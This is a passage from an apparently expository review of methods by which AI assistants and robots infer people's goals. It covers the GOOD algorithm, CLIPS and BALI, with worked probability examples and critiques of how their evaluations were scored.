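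A person can also read a sentence and correct it. Reward weights are convenient for learning from choices, but most users can't interpret a list of thousands of numbers. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried to make such weights readable. They had a language model generate reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humor intensity for movies. They then matched each dimension to a direction in the preference model's numerical representation of the options.

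The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. Each person made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three statements about what the system would infer from it. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then compared predictions that used this feedback with predictions from the same ten dimensions without it:

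| Feedback | Domain | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Participants preferred the profile that used their feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | Moral dilemmas | +4.5 | Yes |
| Change strength | Moral dilemmas | +2.3 | Yes |
| Keep or delete | Movies | −0.7 (not significant) | Yes |
| Change strength | Movies | +2.6 | Yes |

Corrections improved the predictions in three of the four cases and helped most when the system had seen few choices. In the fourth, people preferred a profile that predicted their choices no better. An assistant should therefore not take a shopper's approval of its list of goals as proof that the list is right.

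The ten dimensions were also fixed in advance, so participants could not add new ones. Prose descriptions remove that limit. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a recommendation system that keeps a written profile of each user. Users can edit their profiles, for example by deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror movies. Ma and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether users can correct an assistant by editing its goals.

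Logical formulas are more expressive than weights and have an exact meaning. Russell estimates that the rules of chess take one page in first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects at once, and 100,000 pages in a logic that can't. But a formula can use only defined terms, so it can't represent a shopper's request for something "festive" unless someone has defined that word.

Programs can also express goals that unfold over time. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom and translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. One game included throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A computer can run such a program on a recording of someone playing and award points for full or partial success, while a goal written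 as a sentence includes no such check.

The programs reused common parts, and the five most frequent structures made up almost half of all occurrences. But half of the 126 structures appeared only once, so a designer who prepared only the common ones would have missed much of what people invented. The translation also lost information. Davidson and colleagues note that a vague description can correspond to several programs, and they left out six games because their descriptions were unclear or incomplete. They also don't see an obvious way to write a program for "I want to do well in school". One solution they suggest is to represent such a goal as a probability distribution over programs.

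### What sentences make harder

Two sentences can express the same goal, which splits that goal's probability between them. Suppose the assistant assigns 0.4 to "an ordinary cake", 0.3 to "no dairy" and 0.3 to "dairy-free". The ordinary cake ranks first, even though the assistant assigns a total probability of 0.6 to the shopper wanting no dairy. The Block Words program merged identical words, but merging sentences requires a judgment about meaning. "No dairy" and "lactose-free" look similar, yet lactose-free milk is still dairy and could harm someone with a milk allergy.

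In theory, two sentences express the same goal if exactly the same carts satisfy them, but no assistant can check every cart. Open-universe probability models were designed for this kind of problem, since they can infer that two citations refer to one book. An OU-AG adopts their changing set of objects but has no rule for deciding when two sentences express the same goal. In one test of how well their method ranks goals, Ma and colleagues used 20 candidates, consisting of five answers in four wordings each. They counted the result as correct if any wording of the right answer came first. That is sensible for a test, but an assistant in a shop has no answer key that groups the wordings.

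Another difficulty is that several goals can be true at once. The standard game assumes that exactly one candidate goal is true, so the candidates' probabilities add up to one. The assistant could then never give both "vanilla" and "no dairy" a probability above 0.5, even after the shopper had asked for both. It therefore has to compare sets of goals, such as "vanilla" alone against "vanilla" and "no dairy" together. The number of sets doubles with every new candidate goal.

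A sentence also doesn't determine exactly which carts satisfy it. Computing the reward requires an exact answer for every goal and every cart, but "for 12" doesn't specify how much flour to buy. Either the shopper, a program or a language model has to decide, and any mistake makes the reward wrong. One option is to keep the sentence as the record of the person's request and have a language model write code that checks whether a cart satisfies it, much as the robot method described earlier generated code for a new feature.

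### When counting goals picks the wrong cart

Ma and colleagues don't examine how their reward ranks carts that satisfy different goals. In an example that is not from their paper, a shopper has four goals: "vanilla", "for 12", "under $20" and "no dairy". The shop can't supply a cart that satisfies all four. Cart A has enough vanilla cake ingredients for 12 and costs $18, but it contains milk, butter and cream. Cart B is vanilla and dairy-free, but it serves only eight and costs $24.

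| How the shopper words the goals | Cart A | Cart B |
|---|---|---|
| "vanilla"; "for 12"; "under $20"; "no dairy" | 3 | 2 |
| "vanilla"; "for 12"; "under $20"; "no milk"; "no butter"; "no cream" | 3 | 4 |
| "a dairy-free vanilla cake for 12 under $20" | 0 | 0 |

With the first wording, the assistant prefers cart A, even if the shopper is allergic to milk. Splitting "no dairy" into three goals makes it prefer cart B, although the carts are the same and the request means the same thing for these products. If the shopper puts everything into one sentence, both carts score 0 and the assistant has no preference.

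The problem arises only when goals conflict. If one cart satisfied every goal, it would score highest under all three wordings. But shoppers often have to compromise on price or availability, and that is when an assistant most needs to know which goals matter more.

Giving each goal a weight would help. If "no dairy" were worth 3 points and the others 1 each, cart B would win 4 to 3. The assistant would then have to infer the weights too, and the shopper would have to avoid counting the same wish twice. A designer could instead treat "no dairy" as a constraint that no number of other goals can outweigh. Ma and colleagues say their framework can accommodate constraints and other kinds of preference, so the reward in an OU-AG doesn't have to be a count of goals. They don't use the count to score their own experiments, relying mainly on language models as judges.

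### Results that don't carry over

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a planner can turn the original game into a POMDP, but their proof relies on the fact that the person's only private information is the goal they see at the start. In an OU-AG, the shopper may have new private information at every step, so the proof doesn't apply as it stands. A similar result might hold if the current set of goals captured everything relevant about the earlier ones, but Ma and colleagues don't prove one. The planning problem would also be much larger. With 20 possible goals, the planner would have to consider about a million sets of goals for each cart, instead of 20 single goals.

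Open-universe probability models have a different guarantee. Their usual inference method takes a random walk through possible worlds, in which a step can add or remove an object or change an object's properties. The walk is designed to spend time in each world in proportion to the world's probability. According to Russell, this method converges to the correct answer for any well-formed BLOG model, under standard conditions on how the walk moves between worlds.

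Convergence can take a very long time. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, found that existing general methods were far less efficient than methods for more restricted models. They proved that a faster method was correct, but three years later Russell still considered general-purpose inference too slow for most real applications. Systems designed for a particular task did better. One system that monitors earthquakes and nuclear tests missed 11.1% of events between magnitudes 3 and 4 in 2009, compared with 27.4% for the United Nations' automated bulletin.

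The earthquake system could use a century of seismology to estimate how probable a signal is after an event of a given size. An OU-AG with goals written as sentences has no comparable model of which goals a shopper is likely to have, how those goals change or how they affect what the shopper says. Without those probabilities, a random walk has no defined correct answer to converge to.

Even with them, an assistant could not go through every set of sentences, and Ma and colleagues call exact inference intractable. Their algorithm, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals and estimate which are likely. They don't claim that GOOD's actions are optimal or that its beliefs converge.

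## GOOD, which tracks a shopper's or programmer's goals as sentences

An assistant that can't weigh every possible set of goals has to work with a few good guesses. GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) uses a language model to propose the guesses, discard the poor ones and rank the rest. Ma and colleagues tested it on grocery shopping, chores in a simulated home, and programming. They compared it with an assistant that gives a language model the whole conversation and uses much less computation.

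### One round of GOOD

Each guess is a goal set, a list of up to eight goals that the person might have at the same time. For the cake shopper, one goal set might be "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy", and another "vanilla cake for 12" and "buttercream frosting". After each exchange with the shopper, GOOD does the following:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the current goal sets, and writes a few new ones. The prompt asks for both vague and specific goals, and allows goals that the shopper has only hinted at.
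2. GOOD removes goal sets that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive, including those the assistant has already achieved.
3. It ranks the remaining sets and separates those it is confident about from the others.
4. A planner, which is also a language model, receives the conversation and both groups of goal sets. It can search the stock, change the cart, buy it or ask another question. The prompt tells it to act only on the confident sets and to use questions to find out more about the others.

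The rounds continue until the shopper is satisfied, up to 30 rounds. If the conversation gets too long for the language model, GOOD clears its goal list and starts again.

One goal set, "other", always stays on the list as a placeholder for anything nobody has proposed yet. It is a version of the permanent "something else" candidate that might make an assistant more likely to stop when told to.

### Role-playing a person with each goal

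The ranking step has changed since GOOD first appeared. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) ranked single goals by Bayes' rule, with a language model supplying the likelihoods. Unlike inverse planning, the 2024 version doesn't need a value for every option or a setting for β. It prompts the language model to role-play a person who wants cocoa, for example, and checks the probability the model assigns to the words the real person said.

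This works because a language model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words or parts in "I'd like something sweet" gives the probability of the whole sentence. The program repeats the calculation for a person who wants noodles. It scores the same sentence each time, so the sentence's length doesn't favour either goal.

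The table uses invented likelihoods and starts with all three candidates equally probable:

| Role-play | Likelihood of "something sweet" | Belief | Likelihood of "something refreshing" | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cocoa | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Wants noodles | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| No stated goal | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.83 |

The last row, which Ma and colleagues call the "Unspecified Goal", has the language model role-play a person without specifying what they want. When this row ranks first, as it does for "something refreshing", neither cocoa nor noodles explains the request well, so the program gets new proposals. If it still ranks first, the assistant takes no action that round.

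Like β = 0 for the robot arm, the Unspecified Goal provides an absolute standard for judging the listed goals. Random choice would be too low a standard here, because even a person with no stated goal speaks ordinary English, and almost any goal explains an English sentence better than choosing words at random does.

The 2024 version could only use language models that provide the probability of a sentence they didn't generate, so Ma and colleagues used Llama 3, whose weights are public. In a multiple-choice test with reworded answers, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked the right answer first in 94.4% of questions, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 88.3%. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered these figures by only one or two percentage points.

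But the model estimated the probability of a sentence that was itself the correct answer. The test therefore mainly measured whether the model could match a statement to its paraphrase, which is easier than working out what a shopper means by "something refreshing".

There is some evidence that a separate program should do the Bayesian arithmetic. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models from the now old Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families one coin flip at a time and asked them to predict the next. The models updated their predictions in the right direction, but the larger ones often became far more confident than Bayes' rule justified.

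### Comparing goal sets in pairs

In the 2026 revision, the language model reads the conversation and compares two goal sets at a time. Ma and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models judge more consistently when they compare options in pairs. The method also works with any language model because it needs only the model's answer, not its probabilities.

| Language model's answer | Points |
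|---|---|
| One set is more likely | 2 win points for that set, 2 loss points for the other |
| Both are equally likely | 1 win point each |
| Both are equally unlikely | 1 loss point each |

Each set has two counts, α for wins and β for losses, and both start at 1. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few trials:

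mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

Suppose the shopper has just said "no dairy", and GOOD has three goal sets. Set A is "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". Set B is "vanilla cake for 12" and "buttercream frosting". Set C is "chocolate cake for 12" and "whipped cream". The language model rates A as more likely than B or C, and rates B and C as equally unlikely.

| Goal set | Win points | Loss points | α | β | Mean | Variance |
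|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.0198 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0267 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0267 |

GOOD counts a set as confident if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Set A won both its comparisons but still falls just short. A third win would raise its mean to 7/8, or 0.875. To save money, GOOD compares only 30% of the possible pairs in each round, so the third win may take a while. The pseudocode doesn't reset the counts between rounds, so a set can accumulate wins across rounds.

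In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a thesis on the earlier version, Ma (2025) argues that an assistant should act only on goals it is extremely certain about, which fits these strict settings. Ma and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying several on one of their ten simulated shoppers, and say that users can adjust them to the risk they will accept. Currently, the same thresholds apply to a nut allergy and a favourite brand of vanilla.

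The variance threshold makes no difference at these settings, because any set that passes the mean threshold also passes it. A mean of at least 0.85 requires α to be at least 5.67 times β, and β is never below 1, so the variance is at most about 0.017.

Ma and colleagues describe the result as a distribution over goal sets, but the three means in the example add up to 1.23 rather than 1. If the language model had called all three sets equally likely, each would have scored 0.75, for a total of 2.25; if equally unlikely, each would have scored 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The mean estimates how often a set wins comparisons. A score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance that the shopper wants that set, so the assistant can't use it to calculate whether a question is worth the shopper's time.

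Scores that don't have to add up to one are useful because two overlapping goal sets can both score well, and every set can score badly at once, which would be a sign that the right one is missing. Bayes' rule over a fixed list can't give that sign, because its probabilities must add up to one.

The scores can still produce false confidence. Suppose the shopper needs a gluten-free cake, but GOOD has proposed only a dairy-free cake and three worse ideas. If the dairy-free set beats all three, it scores 0.875 and the assistant starts shopping for it. Extra bad proposals make this more likely, because the dairy-free set easily beats each one. The placeholder "other" can prevent the mistake, since a single loss to it would lower the dairy-free set's score to 0.7. But that requires the language model to detect that the set doesn't fit what the shopper said.

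A long winning record can also hide a recent change in the shopper's goals. A set with ten wins and no losses has α = 21 and β = 1. If the shopper changes their mind and the set loses its next comparison, it still scores 21/24, or 0.875. GOOD would have to detect the change in its removal step or after another loss.

Language models sometimes favour an answer because of where it appears, which may also weaken GOOD. Samanta and colleagues rotated the answer options in their tests to cancel this effect, but GOOD's pseudocode has no such step.

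### Ranking goals is easier than proposing them

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on its own with 30 questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison put it first every time. Asking the language model directly for the best candidate picked it for only 56 to 63% of the questions. With so few questions, a method with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about one time in 25, but the difference between the methods is too large to be luck.

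The advantage disappeared when a language model had to generate the candidates first. Every method then scored between 27% and 37%, or 8 to 11 questions out of 30. If pairwise comparison was still nearly perfect whenever the correct answer was on the list, the generated lists contained it only about a third of the time.

This is the same "chump" problem as in Block Words, though here a much more capable system makes the proposals. It is probably less severe in a shop, because a shopper who wants no dairy will usually say so, and the language model only has to write that down. The low scores are a better guide to goals the shopper never mentions.

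Proposing more goal sets would help, but doubling the number of sets roughly quadruples the comparisons, since ten sets form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. The Block Words program avoided this growth by scoring each word separately.

### Shopping, chores and code

For the full tests, Ma and colleagues wrote profiles of people and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, play them. One shopper, Zoe, is allergic to nuts and wants a light lemon cake. Another chooses dinner by tarot cards. The household users want help with tasks such as making breakfast or tidying a desk. Several programmers want the same short Python function but differ in whether they prefer long variable names, a comment on every line or unit tests.

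The 2024 version had given little reason to prefer a goal list to the full conversation. A language-model judge, which graded results against written instructions, rated it higher at shopping than an assistant that used the whole conversation and no goals, but human ratings showed no significant difference. In the household tasks, neither the judge's grades nor the human ratings differed significantly between the two. The 2024 version did significantly outperform a version that tracked goals without the Bayesian ranking.

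The results were better after the switch to pairwise comparison. An earlier version of the current paper gives scores for ten shoppers and four household users, with six runs for each. "Direct prompting" is a simpler form of GOOD that asks the language model to pick the best goal set. The scores come from a language-model judge, and the times are for a complete run:

| Task and planning model | Full conversation | GOOD, pairwise | GOOD, direct prompting |
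|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.5% (4 min) | 80.4% (6 min) | 84.1% (8 min) |
| Shopping, o4-mini | 78.3% (4 min) | 82.7% (10 min) | 78.3% (43 min) |
| Household, GPT-4.1-mini | 31.5% (4 min) | 66.4% (14 min) | 54.0% (17 min) |
| Household, o4-mini | 44.6% (4 min) | 69.2% (19 min) | 66.8% (54 min) |

Pairwise GOOD did better than using the full conversation in all four rows, by a wide margin in the household tasks. In those tasks, the assistant without a goal list often talked for too long and then repeated useless actions or got stuck. Ma and colleagues think the growing conversation confused its planning.

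The 2026 revision uses newer models, mostly GPT-5.4-mini for planning and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano for ranking. It also adds the programming tasks and an assistant that works from a summary of the conversation. Ma and colleagues report that GOOD matched users' wishes better across the domains, but usually took more rounds, time and money than the assistants without a goal list. The assistant using the summary was usually the cheapest.

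The extra rounds make the comparison hard to interpret, because an assistant that asks more questions learns more whether or not it keeps a list. The list may well prompt the useful questions, but a fair test would let the other assistants ask as many. The simulated people had instructions not to reveal their preferences quickly, which rewards persistence, and they never lose patience, as a real shopper might.

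GOOD also had more chances to do well, because Ma and colleagues tried three or four combinations of models for each form of GOOD and only one for each alternative. Their cost comparisons use whichever combination performed best in each domain. If they chose the main scores the same way, some of GOOD's lead could come from that choice.

Some of the programming tasks give the assistant little opportunity to infer goals. In five of them, the assistant has to fix a real software problem by editing one file, which should take less than 15 minutes. The simulated programmers in these tasks have preferences about branch names, login systems and database migrations, most of which would be irrelevant to such a small fix.

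### How far to trust the judge

Ma and colleagues had people rate some of the results from the earlier version, using three GPT-4.1-mini runs per profile:

| Task | Method | Language-model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Full conversation | 76.2% | 65.1% |
| Shopping | GOOD, pairwise | 81.6% | 74.8% |
| Shopping | GOOD, direct prompting | 83.8% | 76.8% |
| Household | Full conversation | 29.1% | 43.8% |
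| Household | GOOD, pairwise | 75.9% | 63.5% |
| Household | GOOD, direct prompting | 48.1% | 61.9% |

People also rated both forms of GOOD above the full conversation, by about 10 points or more in shopping and 18 or more in the household tasks. This is the best evidence for GOOD because it doesn't depend on a language model's ratings.

The judge is less reliable for finer distinctions. In the household tasks, it rated pairwise GOOD 28 points above direct prompting, while people's ratings of the two differed by less than 2 points. The judge and people also disagreed, in both tasks, about which form of GOOD produced better conversations.

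Ma and colleagues report correlations between the judge and people of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household tasks. But correlating only the three averages for each task in the table gives the same figures. With only three points, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.85, in either direction, about a third of the time.

The human ratings also don't cover the newer models, the programming tasks or the new scoring rules for carts. Under those rules, required ingredients count for 40% of the score, useful additions for 20%, extras for 10% and the absence of forbidden items for 30%. One forbidden item reduces the score for that last part from 10 to 3. Suppose Zoe's cart has all the required ingredients, a useful addition, an extra and a bag of almonds. It scores 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.9 = 7.9, which rounds to 8. A nut-free cart with only the required ingredients scores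 4 + 3 = 7. The cart that could make Zoe ill therefore scores higher, for much the same reason that counting satisfied goals can favour a cart full of dairy.

The rules are also closed lists, which are an awkward fit for a test of open-ended goals. Emily is a simulated shopper who is allergic to dairy and prefers vegan desserts. Her rules deduct points for soy and sesame, although neither is in her profile, so an assistant could learn everything in the profile and still buy something the judge forbids.

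Language-model judges can make cruder mistakes too. In the 2024 tests, the judge sometimes invented the contents of an empty cart and scored them. Ma and colleagues checked its explanations and changed those scores to zero.

The revision also scores interpretability by asking a judge how well the conversation justifies each change to the goals and how clearly each action follows from the goals. The judge's instructions describe the lack of a goal list as a failure, so GOOD has a built-in advantage over assistants that don't keep one. It would be more informative to test whether people who read the list can spot a wrong goal before the assistant acts on it.

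### Whether stronger models still need a list

A better language model might keep track of the goals without writing them down. In the earlier version of GOOD, pairwise GOOD's lead in the household tasks fell from 35 points to 25 when GPT-4.1-mini was replaced with o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering. The scores varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance.

Newer models still have trouble with long conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in conversations where the user reveals details, revises them and switches to different requests. On school math problems, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and three other models fell steadily as the number of changes grew.

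*Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence that a written record helps. The method records what the user wants, what information is missing, which conditions apply and what the assistant's tools have returned. It marks each request as active, pending, completed or blocked. For example, if a flight search shows that a ticket's fare class doesn't allow changes, the method marks the request to change the flight as blocked and moves on to cancelling and rebooking, while keeping the user's request for a checked bag.

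They tested the method on eight language models and compared it with giving each model its full history. GPT-5.5, the strongest of them, improved on every test:

| Test | Full history | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service, average success | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Airline customer service, success in all four attempts | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Requests that combine several services | 22.5 | 29.8 |
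| Requests with unstated preferences, overall score | 0.368 | 0.415 |
| Preferences the assistant drew out of the user | 28.5% | 33.5% |

The benefit did not shrink as the models got stronger. The overall score for requests with unstated preferences rose by about 13% for both GPT-5.5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini. When Tao and colleagues removed the method's tracking of requests, missing information and conditions, GPT-4.1 lost about 60% of its gain on these requests. It lost only about 20% when they removed the record of tool results. The users were again simulated, and stronger models than GPT-5.5 have come out since.

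The contents of the record matter a lot. Having GPT-5.5 only restate its goal and situation at every turn raised its score on unstated preferences from 0.368 to 0.378. Periodically replacing the history with a summary lowered its success in retail customer service from 77.5% to 52%, probably because summaries lose details such as order numbers.

Tao and colleagues' record also takes much less computation than GOOD, because the assistant updates it as part of each reply, with no extra calls to a language model. The assistant also finished tasks in fewer turns than the alternatives they tested. But the record holds a single account of what the user wants, with no rival candidates and no scores. Its success therefore supports writing goals down, but not the other half of GOOD, which is keeping and scoring rival candidates.

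There is less evidence for the other half, weighing several goal sets against each other. People rated pairwise GOOD and direct prompting about equally, although both forms keep competing sets. In *BayesBench*, models inferred which of four types a film viewer belonged to, then predicted that viewer's rating of another film. Having a model base its prediction on the type it considered most likely could improve the result, but the models still made poor use of what they had inferred. A better test of GOOD would give one current model the same conversations, once with a single written goal list and once with several competing lists, and allow the same number of questions each time.

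## A kitchen robot that combines words and actions

GOOD learns what a shopper wants only from what the shopper says, and the Block Words program learns only from what the builder does. Someone cooking a meal provides both kinds of evidence. They may ask for "something sweet" and then put a pan on the stove, but neither clue alone identifies the dish.

Suppose a robot considers four dishes equally likely. People who want a sweet dish ask for "something sweet" with probability 0.4, and people who want a savoury one do so with probability 0.1. Likewise, people making a hot dish start with the pan with probability 0.4, and people making a cold one with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

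| Dish | After the words only | After the action only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oatmeal (sweet, hot) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Parfait (sweet, cold) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Stew (savoury, hot) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Salad (savoury, cold) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

### Combining the evidence over a fixed list

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces an assistant called CLIPS that combines evidence in this way. In one test task, a person wants one of four gems, and the assistant can help by fetching keys and unlocking doors. The person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys.

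CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both players, carries out their own part, and mentions a few of the steps aloud. A planner works out such plans for each gem. A language model then estimates how probable the person's sentence is as a summary of each plan, and CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the person's moves. If the yellow gem turns out to be the likely goal, the assistant fetches the red key that opens the way to it.

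The assistant doesn't count its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. If it did, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude from its own idleness that the goal required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested versions of CLIPS that ignored either the words or the actions. The table shows the average probability each version gave to the true goal:

| Evidence | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
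|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

People who saw the gem puzzles gave the true goal 0.67 on average. The researchers wrote the scenarios to vary how much the words and actions revealed, so the size of these gaps depends partly on their choices. But the three versions differ only in the evidence they use, so comparing them isolates the effect of combining words and actions.

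CLIPS considers every possible goal, which is practical with four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are many more goals and plans, and that their assistant can't ask questions. The building robot that Mangalindan and colleagues tested with five graduate students can talk with its partner, but like CLIPS, it compares goals from a set of feasible ones.

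### Cooking without a list of recipes

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, do without the list. Their method, BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), controls a robot that cooks with a person. The two take turns, one step at a time, and the person goes first. The robot knows the ingredients, the appliances and the possible steps, such as pouring and blending, but it has no list of dishes. At each turn, it does the following:

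1. A language model condenses what the person has said and done into one sentence. The sentence covers the likely dish, the stage of cooking, the items in use and sensible next steps, which keeps the robot from overreacting to a single ambiguous action.
2. A language model proposes dishes that fit the evidence and scores each one. Dishes join or leave the list as the person says and does more.
3. If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks a question and updates its list with the answer.
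4. The robot looks a few steps ahead, alternating between its own steps and the person's. A language model removes steps that don't fit the likely dishes.
5. Another language model scores how relevant each step is to each dish and to each of the person's stated wishes. The robot chooses the sequence with the highest total, carries out its first step, and plans again on its next turn.

The score of a single step a is

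S(a) = Σ w_g × F_g(a) + Σ w_l × F_l(a)

F_g(a) is the step's relevance to dish g, and F_l(a) is its relevance to a wish l, such as "healthy". The designer can tune the weights w_g and w_l. With invented relevance scores and all weights set to 1, the totals might be:

| Next step | Fruit oatmeal | Fruit parfait | "Healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch oats | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Fetch yogurt | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
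| Fill a pan with water | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Fetch chocolate chips | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The robot fetches the oats, which both dishes need, so it can help before inferring which dish the person is making. With equal weights, though, the totals would be the same even if oatmeal were nine times as likely as parfait. Ghose and colleagues don't say whether their weights depend on how likely each dish is.

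### When the robot asks

BALI measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(g) = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of dish g, and the examples use natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when one dish has all the probability. It is highest when all n dishes on the list are equally likely, and then equals log n. The robot asks a question if

H(g) > C_q(t) × log n

where C_q(t) is the cost of interrupting the person at time t. Suppose four dishes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.28 and log 4 is 1.39, so the robot asks if the cost is below 1.28 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.92.

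This ratio measures how close the belief is to an even split, regardless of the number of dishes. It is 1 when all the dishes are equally likely, whether there are two or twenty.

The penalty for asking is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row. If the penalty falls from 1 to 0.5 over five turns, the robot in the example would not ask again immediately, but it would one turn later, when the penalty is 0.9.

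The rule covers only the dishes on the list. If the language model proposes only one dish, and it is wrong, the entropy is zero and the robot never asks.

Ghose and colleagues say the rule compares a question's expected benefit with its cost, but H(g) measures the robot's total uncertainty, not how much a question would reduce it. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses a more direct rule, under which the robot stops asking when even the best question would cost more than the information it provides. If no question could separate two equally likely salads, a robot following this rule would not ask one, but BALI's robot might.

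How disruptive a real interruption is also depends on more than the time since the last one. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 people memorize ten words while walking to a workstation, and a robot fetched the pen they would need there. The robot's questions hardly affected how many words people remembered, but people rated it as less helpful when it asked. Participants found "What station are you going to?" significantly more distracting than no question, but not yes-or-no questions. Questions from five metres away were also more distracting, while asking at the start or midway made no significant difference. The round without questions always came first, so the order may explain some of these results.

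A robot can sometimes find out what it needs without asking. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that fetches the ingredients a salad and a stew have in common, then lets the person make the next move. The robot can then tell which dish the person is making by whether they put the kale in a pan (stew) or a bowl (salad). This works where talking is impractical, but the robot needs a fixed list of recipes and ways to make them. BALI's step scores don't reward steps that lead the person to reveal their goal, so BALI relies on questions.

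### Choosing between two questions

To choose a question, BALI estimates how much each one would reduce entropy on average. This is the question's expected information gain.

Suppose the four dishes in the example are fruit oatmeal (0.4), fruit parfait (0.3), a berry smoothie (0.2) and chocolate oatmeal (0.1). If the person answers "warm" to "Do you want something warm or chilled?", only the two oatmeals remain. Their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50. If the answer is "chilled", the parfait and the smoothie have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the question reduces entropy from 1.28 to an average of 0.59, a reduction of 0.69.

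The robot uses its relevance scores to estimate how probable each answer would be for someone who wanted a given dish. For simplicity, however, Ghose and colleagues assume that all answers to a question are equally likely overall. That happens to be true of "warm or chilled", but it can make the robot choose a worse question:

| Question | Probability of each answer | Actual expected reduction | Reduction if answers were equally likely |
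|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm or chilled?" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Do you want chocolate?" | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

A "yes" to chocolate would identify the dish, but nine times out of ten the person would say "no" and leave three dishes on the list. The robot overrates the chocolate question and asks it first because it treats the two answers as equally likely. (The example assumes that the robot rescales its beliefs to add up to one after each answer.) The robot could avoid this error without collecting more information, because the probabilities of the dishes and of the answers for each dish determine how likely each answer is overall.

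### Results with simulated cooks

Ghose and colleagues had a language model write 50 wishes, such as "sweet", "warm" and "breakfast", then matched the wishes by hand to 30 recipes. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of wishes, 967 shared at least one recipe. For each of those pairs, a simulated person stated the two wishes and made one of the matching recipes without mistakes. The recipes took 22.7 steps on average.

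In the open-ended setting, the robot did not know the recipes. The researchers then repeated the trials in a closed setting, where the robot had the list of all 30. A mistake is a step that the recipe did not require. The small language model was Phi-4-mini and the large one was Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current models.

| Method | Top guess correct, open | Top guess correct, closed | Mistakes, open | Mistakes, closed |
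|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 53.5% | 13.09 | 6.20 |
| Large language model alone | 45.4% | 51.2% | 11.40 | 6.21 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 49.1% | 13.44 | 4.98 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 62.5% | 4.90 | 1.92 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 64.0% | 4.10 | 1.64 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | – | 3.12 | – |

With GOOD, an average meal took about 36 steps, including 13.44 mistakes. Since the partners alternate, the robot performed about 18 of those steps, and roughly three quarters of its steps were useless. With BALI without questions, a little over a third of the robot's steps were useless.

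BALI without questions picked the right dish only slightly more often than GOOD but made far fewer mistakes. Most of the drop in mistakes must therefore have come from how it chose its steps. The right dish was among its top three guesses 98.1% of the time, compared with 89.8% for GOOD. A robot that chooses steps useful for several likely dishes can help even when its top guess is wrong.

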